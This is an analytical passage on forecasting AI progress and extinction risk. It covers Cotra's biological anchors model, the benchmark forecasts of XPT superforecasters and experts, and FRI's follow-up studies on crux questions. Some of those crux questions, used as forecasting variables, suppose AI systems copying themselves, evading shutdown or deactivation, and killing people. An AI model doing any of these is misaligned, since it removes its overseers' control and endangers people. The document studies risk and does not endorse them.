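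Training costs matter to the larger disagreement because some models of AI timelines depend on them. The best known is the "biological anchors" model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer could afford the computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Leaving out its upper limits on each kind of progress, the calculation is

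affordable computing in year t = S(t) × F(t) × A(t)

Here S is the money spent on the largest training run, F is the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys, and A is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the computing needed since 2020. Cotra compared the product with the amount of computing that 2020 algorithms would need. She was very uncertain about that amount, so she gave it a wide probability distribution, based partly on estimates of the computation done by a human brain and by evolution. The model's probability for a given year is the chance that a developer can afford the amount needed.

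The XPT had included questions about all three quantities on the right-hand side, so FRI and Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into the model. About 31 superforecasters had answered each question.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Estimate available by 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ (2024) | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Years for computing prices to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | |
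| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | about $60 million |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | |
| Years for algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.75 (past rate) |

With Cotra's inputs, the model gives a 46% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' median inputs, it gives a 20% chance, and the median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. Of the inputs, spending growth makes the most difference.

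By 2023, the superforecasters' forecasts for the cost of the largest training run and the price of computing had both proved wrong. The estimated actual price was outside their 90% range. Cotra's price forecast had also proved too pessimistic, though by much less. Her number in the table comes from a 2022 revision, which raised her original figure more than ninefold because a better chip had come out, large companies paid less than the list price, and developers were using their chips more efficiently. The XPT question was about retail prices, which explains some of the gap.

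Old data explain more of it. One team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and had therefore predicted future prices worse than those already achieved. As with GPT-4's cost, their forecasts for 2024 started from a mistaken view of 2022.

Superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about how fast algorithms would improve, although an analysis from December 2022 found that past progress had been even faster than they forecast. The comparison is loose because the XPT asked only about image recognition, and Cotra expected slower progress on a broad goal like transformative AI than on a narrow test. When Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' rate by a factor of 1.7 to allow for this, the model's results barely changed.

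The forecasts for later decades can't be scored yet, but the one for spending already looks poor. Doubling every 8.4 years from $35 million gives about $300 million in 2050, less than twice the Metaculus figure of $178 million.

Hadshar and FRI repeated the exercise with a model that Epoch AI released in May 2023, which uses scaling laws instead of biology to estimate the computing needed for transformative AI. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs, 2052 with the XPT experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth again mattered most.

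The superforecasters themselves did not believe any of these dates. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters gave 3.8% in FRI's survey. The XPT also had no question about how much computing transformative AI would need, which critics of the exercise considered the most important number in the model. Someone who thinks the requirement is low can accept all the superforecasters' inputs and still expect transformative AI soon.

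### Two tests of language models

The other early checks used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems. MATH contains problems from American high school mathematics competitions, and the system has to produce each answer itself. Its creators tried it on computer science students, who scored between 40% and 90%. When they released MATH in January 2021, the best model scored about 7%, and they thought larger models alone would not bring much progress.

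MMLU, released in September 2020, tests knowledge of many academic and professional subjects with multiple-choice questions, some taken from practice material for graduate school admission tests. Guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 scored 44%, and experts in each subject would score an estimated 89.8%.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a website where forecasters compete for prizes. They predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. This is how the first year went:

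| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the crowd's 90% range. According to Piper, the forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did, and he suspected that most of his colleagues had too.

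The contest's flaws included small prizes, about $80 per person for each benchmark, and a website that limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

### Steinhardt's 2023 comparison

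After this miss, Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022. A year later he compared them with those of the Hypermind and Metaculus crowds and the XPT's participants. By the June 30, 2023 deadline, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

- Steinhardt had been slightly too high on MATH, where the result fell at his 41st percentile, and too low on MMLU, where it fell at his 66th.
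- Metaculus had given similar forecasts with slightly faster progress, and he judged them a little better than his own.
- Hypermind's range included the MATH result, but its MMLU median had been only 72.5% in July 2022, and the result was far above its range.

The XPT had no question about 2023, so Steinhardt used its forecasts for 2024. The 2024 results were not yet known, so he substituted Metaculus's forecast from August 2023, which had medians of 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU. He then calculated how likely the 2024 score was to exceed each group's 95th percentile. For a well-calibrated group, that should happen about 5% of the time.

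| Chance of exceeding the 95th percentile | MATH | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | |

He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind. The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as his 80.7%, but they gave less probability to scores well above that.

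This was weak evidence for a ranking. The XPT groups' scores depended on another forecast, made by people who had seen GPT-4. The two benchmarks were also not independent, since GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a version of it set the MATH record. Still, the order of the two XPT groups stayed the same when the questions resolved. Both groups had given low odds to the final benchmark scores, and the superforecasters had given the lowest.

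The superforecasters may have done worse partly because they knew less about recent AI results. In the summer of 2022, their first-round 95th percentile for MATH at the end of 2024 was 55%, although Google's Minerva model had just scored 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts, so many of them had probably not heard about Minerva when they first answered. People working in AI were more likely to know about it. Up-to-date information helps much more in a two-year forecast than in a forecast for 2100.

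### Do forecasts of slow progress just fail sooner?

A reader of FRI's results objected in 2023 that pessimistic forecasts about AI progress tend to fail earlier than optimistic ones, so the superforecasters might look worse than they were. The reasoning is sound for any record, such as the highest test score or the most expensive training run, because a record can only rise. If a training run cost $60 million in 2022, a forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024 is already too low, but nobody can prove a forecast of $1 billion too high until the deadline.

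The MATH benchmark shows how much the date of a check can matter. Google published the Minerva result on June 30, 2022, the last day that counted for the Hypermind contest. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have overestimated AI progress.

The objection doesn't change how the superforecasters compare with the XPT's experts on training costs. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million, so any answer above $50 million would be closer to the experts' figure. If GPT-4 cost about $60 million to train, as estimated, the experts were certain to finish closer, however little spending grew afterward.

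This point matters more in the comparison with Cotra. If her $1 billion was a forecast for the start of 2025, a largest run of $178 million would make her forecast 5.6 times too high and the superforecasters' 5.1 times too low, so the errors would be about the same size. If she meant the end of 2025, her forecast was much closer than theirs. Her path to $1 billion had spending double about every six months, which implies $250 million at the end of 2024, only 1.4 times too high.

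Cotra had also thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. The training costs of GPT-3 ($4.6 million) and GPT-4 ($60 million) suggest that both forecasts were too high, unless a company kept a more expensive run secret. Forecasts of fast progress can therefore also fail early if they have early deadlines.

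Later results include more overestimates of progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, was 88%, and the final score was 81%. The XPT's clearest examples come from climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

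## The search for near-term questions that separate the two camps, 2023 to 2024

A question about 2030 can help show which of two groups is right about 2100 only if the groups answer it differently. The XPT's experts and superforecasters gave different answers on training costs, but they gave similar answers to many other short-run questions while disagreeing sharply about extinction. Morris, writing with FRI about its plans for further research, concluded that at least some of the questions had failed as early indicators.

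This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that the experts' view is right rather than the superforecasters':

odds after = odds before × P(outcome | experts' view) ÷ P(outcome | superforecasters' view)

if both views give the outcome 60%: odds after = odds before × 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = odds before

If the outcome fails to happen, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 and the odds again stay the same.

Two groups with similar median forecasts can still disagree about how likely extreme results are. Suppose both groups' median forecast for a test result is 80 points, but one gives a 10% chance to a result above 95 and the other gives 2%. A result above 95 would then favor the first group by a factor of five.

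FRI looked for better indicators in two follow-up studies. In one, people from both sides searched together, and in the other, researchers interviewed experts one at a time.

### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. Of the 22 participants, 11 were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The other 11, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of the concerned group.

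Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion, for a million years. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Because FRI chose participants who disagreed, the final gap of about 170-fold does not show how far experts in general differ from superforecasters.

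Even the small change in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the political response to AI risk that followed the release of GPT-4.

The project addressed some of the complaints about effort in the XPT. Its median skeptic worked for 80 hours and its median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. By the end, each group could list the other's main arguments much as that group did itself. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, although some participants still felt misunderstood.

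Much of the work went into finding cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the larger risk. Participants and researchers thought of about 250. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. All but one were due to resolve by 2030.

### Measuring the value of a question

The Evidence Ratio in the 2022 proposal ignored how likely an event was. Both follow-up studies used a measure that takes this into account, called value of information (VOI). Let U be the catastrophe and C the event that the crux asks about:

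VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability q is from an old probability p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it does not, she must lower her estimate to 15.7%, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%.

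- If it happens, D = 0.28 × log(0.28 ÷ 0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72 ÷ 0.80) = 0.00797.
- If it does not, D = 0.157 × log(0.157 ÷ 0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843 ÷ 0.80) = 0.00267.
- VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

An oracle that told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 on the same scale, so her question is worth 2.1% of the maximum. The percentage can be used to compare people who start from very different estimates, since someone whose estimate starts at 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove.

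Alice's question would have ranked among the best for the concerned group.

### The best cruxes

For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030, which was worth 1.15% of the maximum to the median skeptic. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, which was worth 2.43% to that group. That result would not change the median skeptic's forecast at all. These questions make poor early indicators because a change of opinion would show that persuasive evidence had appeared but not what the evidence was.

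Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Progress in AI's abilities also mattered less than public debate suggests. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel math problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave 10%. The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it did not.

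Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each answer should reduce the disagreement within each of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. It was the strongest crux for 49 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. No other question was the strongest for more than seven.

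The pair with the median result were a skeptic and a concerned participant with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

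Combining the two forecasts gives the finding a 22% chance. With that weight, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. (A plain weighted average of the last two gaps is 21.7. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which probably explains the difference.)

A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart. The expected agreement comes from the more likely case, in which testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. Even that depends on whose probability of a positive finding is right. Using Yael's 31.5%, her expected future estimate is still 22.9% and the expected gap doesn't shrink. Using Blake's 15%, the gap shrinks to about 20.9 points. A person who expected the evidence to lower their estimate on average should have lowered it already, so both sides can expect a large convergence from a question only if they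 already disagree about its answer.

Nobody found a nearly perfect crux for the real participants, but Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate one with a hypothetical pair. One person puts the probability of extinction at 1% and the other at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1% if it did not. Their whole disagreement is then about whether that growth will happen, which they will know in 2030.

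Small changes in procedure also changed some answers a lot. One question asked whether AI would kill people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement objected that the detailed criteria for the METR question differed greatly in difficulty, and that meeting one of them would take a team of human engineers.

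### Asking experts for warning signs

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) instead interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for a plausible event by 2030 that would substantially change that probability. The interviewer then asked for a second event by a later date, usually 2050, assuming the first had happened, and then for a third. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of how the risk changes depending on which events happen. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would earn $1,000.

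The researchers wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters, all skeptics from the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute rating each one. The researchers then chose a smaller set to be rated for about 20 minutes per question. For comparison, they had the superforecasters rate popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a similar website. Eleven concerned experts also rated some of the questions, with four to six experts rating each one.

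The interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070 the ratio was 11, but it was not statistically significant. These are some of the ratings, as percentages of the maximum VOI:

| Event | Due by | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet or housing | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
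| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Experts judge that making an extinction-level pathogen will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI wins a well-known bet about the Turing test (a popular website question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response does not reduce the danger | 2050 | 6.34% | |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
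| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The ninefold result is less impressive than it sounds because both values were small. The average interview question due by 2030 was worth only 1.2% of the maximum to the superforecasters, so the popular ones were worth between 0.1% and 0.2%. The comparison also favored the interview questions, because the same superforecasters' quick ratings had helped select them from the 75, while the researchers selected the website questions mainly by popularity. As a check, the researchers had included two interview questions chosen at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings, and these ranked 13th and 20th of the 23 questions. Interviews followed by a filter can evidently find better questions than popularity does, but the study does not show how much of the improvement came from the interviews.

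With eight raters, one person can decide the ranking. The top question for 2030, about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, owed its score to a superforecaster who thought the event had a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% of the maximum on this person's forecasts and averaged about 0.5% on those of the other seven. The pathogen question had broader support. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between individual questions in either group, and they advise against giving the rankings much weight.

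Several events together could matter much more than any one of them. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four highly rated questions, two due by 2030 and two by 2050. If all four events happened, their average estimate of the risk of extinction would rise from 0.94% to 10%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%. The adversarial collaboration didn't test combinations, so the combined effect of a whole set of answers by 2030 could be larger than its figure of 5% for one crux.

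### Do the camps disagree mainly about what happens after 2030?

The adversarial collaboration provides some evidence that they do. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

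The skeptics and the concerned group also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the centuries. People with these views could easily make the same forecasts for 2024 and still disagree about 2100.

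The ratings in the second study are partly consistent with this. For the concerned experts, the interview questions due by 2030 were worth 0.7% of the maximum on average, and those due between 2050 and 2070 were worth 5.9%. For the superforecasters, the averages were 1.2% and 1.5%. Waiting until 2070 might therefore resolve much of the experts' uncertainty but little of the superforecasters'.

Setting a later deadline also doesn't guarantee that participants will agree on what an answer means. The collaboration's one question with a later deadline was whether the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group put the probability at 43%, and the skeptics put it at 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as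 a sign that people had learned to control AI.

The groups did disagree about some near-term events. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, while the skeptics gave 10%. By Bayes' rule, such a requirement would raise the odds of the concerned group's view eightfold, and its absence would raise the odds of the skeptics' view by a factor of 4.5. Yet this was one of the six questions that had no value for the median member of either group, because neither thought the answer would change the risk.

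An outside observer could still learn from it. Someone who began with equal trust in both groups would estimate the risk of catastrophe at about 11%, halfway between the groups' medians. After such a law, the observer would trust the concerned group more and raise the estimate to about 19%. Without one, the estimate would fall to about 4%. This reasoning works only if forecasters who are right about regulation in 2030 are more likely to be right about catastrophe by 2100, which is the second step of the inference behind the XPT.

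The XPT's questions about test scores and computing costs depend on the same assumption. FRI had consulted experts on the tournament's questions, but McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that this did not identify the most informative ones. In the adversarial collaboration, no answer to similar questions about AI's abilities would have changed the median skeptic's estimate of the risk by much. The XPT's results on such questions are therefore relevant to extinction mainly as evidence about the forecasters, and only where the two groups' forecasts differed.

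## The AI questions that had resolved by mid-2025

The two groups' forecasts did differ on AI progress, and the experts' were closer to the first results. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) highlighted four of these results. Three were benchmark scores, and the fourth was a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for high school students. Both groups had thought progress this fast was unlikely, especially the superforecasters.

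| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

### What these probabilities mean

FRI's summary does not define the probability "assigned to the achieved outcome." The natural reading is the probability of a test score at least as high as the actual one, because nobody gives much probability to a score of exactly 94.8%.

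On numerical questions about AI, participants gave five percentiles, as Hadshar explains. Suppose a forecaster gave these for a test:

| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 60 | 72 | 80 | 87 | 95 |

A best score of 91 would lie halfway between the forecaster's 75th and 95th percentiles, at about the 85th. The forecaster therefore gave about a 15% chance to a score that high or higher.

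For a question about when something will happen, the percentiles are dates, and the probability is the share of the forecast that falls on or before the actual date. Someone whose 5th percentile was July 2024 and whose 25th was July 2028 gave about a 10% chance to the event happening by July 2025, because that date is a quarter of the way between the two. Below the 5th percentile, there is no earlier date to interpolate from, so the probability depends on a guess about the shape of the tail. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad was estimated this way, so it is probably the least precise number in the table.

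A well-calibrated forecaster should average 50% on probabilities of this kind, not 100%, because results should land above and below their median equally often. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY means that the score was only slightly above their median, while the superforecasters' 20.1% puts it at about their 80th percentile.

The averages can be turned into a rough test. Treat each group as one well-calibrated forecaster and assume that the four questions are independent. For an average probability a of 25% or less,

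chance of an average this low = (4a)⁴ ÷ 24

That gives about 4% for the experts and 0.1% for the superforecasters. If the four results counted as a single surprise, the chances would be 24.6% and 9.7%. So the experts could have been well calibrated and somewhat unlucky, especially if the questions are closely related, but this is harder to argue for the superforecasters.

### MATH and MMLU

Both questions were about the best score that any AI system would achieve. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) gives the target dates as 2024 and 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's posts on X describe the forecasts as being for June 2025. The six months between the end of 2024 and June 2025 matter little for MATH, because scores already had little room to improve by the end of 2024.

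Barnett (2021) set up a similar Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, ten months before the XPT closed. It resolved at 94.8%, the score of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so the error rate fell by about 90% in two and a half years.

This figure doesn't fit easily with FRI's probabilities. According to Steinhardt, the AI experts' median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so a score as high as 94.8% should have had a probability of about 5%, not 21.4%. FRI may have recorded a lower score. Linear interpolation between the experts' median and 95th percentile gives a score of about 89.5% for a 21.4% chance.

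Or FRI may have averaged the individual probabilities. If five experts put the probability of a result at 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 60%, the median is 5% but the average is 21.6%. The 21.4% might then reflect a few experts who expected very fast progress and a majority who did not. Under either explanation, the result was well above what the typical expert expected.

The rules about tools could also have changed the answer. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs reached 84.3% on MATH, and readers of Steinhardt's comparison argued about whether it should count. Barnett's question excluded calculators, which the people who took the test did not have either. One commenter, who had helped collect the benchmark's human scores, defended the exclusion because some of the problems come from a contest whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. A program can try them all,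 which tests whether a model can write a short script rather than whether it can solve the problem.

The same commenter saw no problem with calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams behind it allow them. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, less than five months after the XPT closed, and o1 reached about 92% in 2024, above the 89.8% that MMLU's creators estimated for human experts in each subject. The superforecasters gave the MMLU result the lowest probability of the three benchmark scores, perhaps because they expected progress to slow near the human level. There is no reason for a multiple-choice test to become harder for a model at that level.

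### QuALITY

QuALITY tests whether a system can understand a long text. Researchers at New York University released it in December 2021. Each question has four possible answers and concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), longer than most language models could then process at once. The question writers read the whole passage and tried to write questions that a reader couldn't answer by skimming. At release, the best model the researchers tried answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, while people answered 93.5%.

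There is more than one way to report a score on this test. The researchers also defined a hard subset, made up of questions that most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the passage. And they proposed a score like the one the SAT, the American college admission test, once used:

score = (right answers − wrong answers ÷ 3) ÷ number of questions

Skipped questions count for nothing, and pure guessing scores zero on average.

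Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) used both the hard subset and this formula, with a deadline of January 1, 2025. It resolved at 69.7, which is about 77% correct if the system answered everything. The crowd's median was 80.6, and the middle half of its forecast ran from 71.4 to 89.3. Forecasters overestimated AI progress on this version of the test, even though they could update their forecasts until the deadline.

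If the XPT used the same version, its superforecasters gave about a 20% chance to a score that the Metaculus crowd thought more than 75% likely. It may have used plain accuracy on the full test, in which case the two forecasts aren't comparable. The Metaculus result also shows a weakness of questions about records, which is that a record rises only if someone runs the test and reports the score. By 2024 AI companies had mostly moved on to newer benchmarks, so the best reported score was probably lower than the best available model could have achieved.

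### The Mathematical Olympiad

Participants forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the IMO. Contestants write full proofs for six problems over two days, which in 2025 were July 15 and 16. Shortly beforehand, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had reached a gold-level score, though Google DeepMind's systems had missed one by one point in 2024. Within days of the 2025 contest, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their models had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The IMO awards medals only to human contestants, so FRI had to accept a gold-level performance as a win.

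The experts gave this about a 1 in 12 chance and the superforecasters about 1 in 43. Of the four results, it was the most surprising to both groups.

The Olympiad question is also the only one of the four whose inclusion in FRI's results depended on its outcome. The benchmark questions would have resolved on schedule whatever the scores were, but the Olympiad question resolved in time only because an AI reached gold. If every system had failed, the question would have stayed open, and no forecaster would have gotten credit for doubting that gold would come by 2025. Other XPT questions about dates, such as when an AI would have written three bestsellers, remained open because the events hadn't happened. Leaving out the Olympiad question raises the averages to 30.0% for the experts and 12.2% for the superforecasters. The selection effect therefore makes both groups look somewhat worse but doesn't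 explain the gap between them.

By late 2026, MATH and MMLU were too easy to distinguish the strongest models. AFP reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores for their systems at that year's Olympiad.

### How strongly do the four results favor the experts?

By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that the experts had the better picture of AI progress by the ratio of the two groups' probabilities. If the four results are independent, the ratios can be multiplied together:

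2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

Someone who began with equal trust in both groups would end up about 98% sure that the experts understood AI progress better. (Strictly, the benchmark questions call for the probability of scores close to the actual one, not of everything above it. FRI's summary gives only one probability per group, so the product is an approximation.)

If all four results reflect one underlying surprise, only one of the ratios should count. The odds then rise by a factor of about 2 to 4, and the same person ends up between 67% and 80% sure.

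An invented example shows how correlation shrinks the evidence. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow. Experts give fast progress a 30% chance and superforecasters give it 7%, but they agree about everything else. If progress is fast, each of the four results has a 70% chance. If it is slow, each has a 5% chance. For a single result, the groups' forecasts are then

- experts: 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 24.5%
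- superforecasters: 0.07 × 0.70 + 0.93 × 0.05 = 9.6%

These are very close to the real averages. But the odds do not keep multiplying as more results come in:

| Results that happen | Odds multiplied by | If the results were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 43 |

After two results, fast progress is almost certain, so two more add almost nothing. The factor can't exceed 0.30 ÷ 0.07, or 4.3, however many results arrive, because the groups disagree only about whether progress will be fast.

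The AI questions were only partly independent. A few companies produced all the leading models, and a single model, o1, did very well on both MATH and MMLU. MATH and the Olympiad also both test mathematics. However, GPT-4 knew enough in 2023 to pass MMLU but could not write a proof, and AI could easily have missed Olympiad gold in 2025 after doing well on the other three tests. The Olympiad result therefore adds information beyond the MMLU score.

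The true factor is between 4 and 65, and the shared causes suggest that it is much closer to 4. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Only five to nine AI experts answered some of the tournament's other AI questions, and if similar numbers answered these, one or two unusually bold forecasters could have produced much of the experts' advantage.

### The other AI questions

FRI's summary mentions "other AI progress indicators" among the 38 resolved questions but does not list them. Hadshar describes three AI questions that were due to resolve at the end of 2024 and so are probably among them. One was about the cost of the largest training run, which both groups underestimated, the superforecasters by more. The other two were about the price of computing power and the efficiency of training.

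For the price question, forecasters estimated the lowest retail price, in 2021 dollars, of a processor that can do a billion operations per second. The superforecasters' median forecast had already proved too high by 2023. Those who expected high prices cited slower price declines since 2010, the physical limits of chips and a possible war over Taiwan. Some of these concerns were reasonable for 2050, but the 2024 price depended mostly on chips that manufacturers were already selling or designing.

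The efficiency question used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Participants forecast how many times less computing a newer program would need than AlexNet, a program from 2012, to learn to classify the photographs equally well. An earlier study had found that the amount needed halved every 13 to 16 months. The superforecasters' rate of one halving about every 19 months would cut it by a factor of 2.4 over two years. Epoch AI's estimate from past progress, one halving every nine months, would cut it by a factor of 6.3 over the same period.

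*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares both groups with Epoch AI on the broader question of how much algorithms improve each year. Epoch AI's range works out to a factor of 1.6 to 4.5 a year, the experts' to 1.4 to 1.7, and the superforecasters' to 1.2 to 1.6. The experts were again a little closer to Epoch AI, but the two groups were much closer to each other than to the top of Epoch AI's range.

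As with the benchmarks, progress or spending exceeded the forecasts on all three questions. The efficiency evidence is the weakest because it compares rates of improvement, rather than a 2024 forecast with a measured result. One team had also warned that researchers rarely updated the source for the efficiency question, so the official answer might lag behind real progress.

The direction of the errors varies between tournaments. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters in a Metaculus contest with cash prizes underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing, numbers of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Forecasters seem to underestimate benchmark scores more consistently than they underestimate AI as a whole.

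### Why both groups expected less

The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, which drew most people's attention to language models. This excuses participants' views about AI in general more than their benchmark forecasts, because ChatGPT did not raise the records on MATH or MMLU. The big jump on MATH had come from Google's Minerva, whose score had been public for four months when the tournament closed. Metaculus forecasters, working with similar information in the summer of 2022, predicted the results on both benchmarks more accurately.

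Many superforecasters treated the excitement about AI as a repeat of earlier hype. But the earlier failed predictions were mostly about when machines would match human intelligence, so they are a poor guide to next year's test scores. Scores on MMLU had risen from 44% to 67.5% in less than two years, and a forecaster who looked only at recent benchmarks would have had little reason to expect the rise to stop.

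The assumption that growth would slow appears in the teams' explanations. On ImageNet efficiency, Hadshar reports that continuing the current growth rate produced forecasts above the median, while the median forecast and those below it all assumed a slowdown. Some participants argued that very high growth rates are hard to sustain and tend to fall back toward the average. That is true eventually, but not necessarily within the little more than two years these questions covered.

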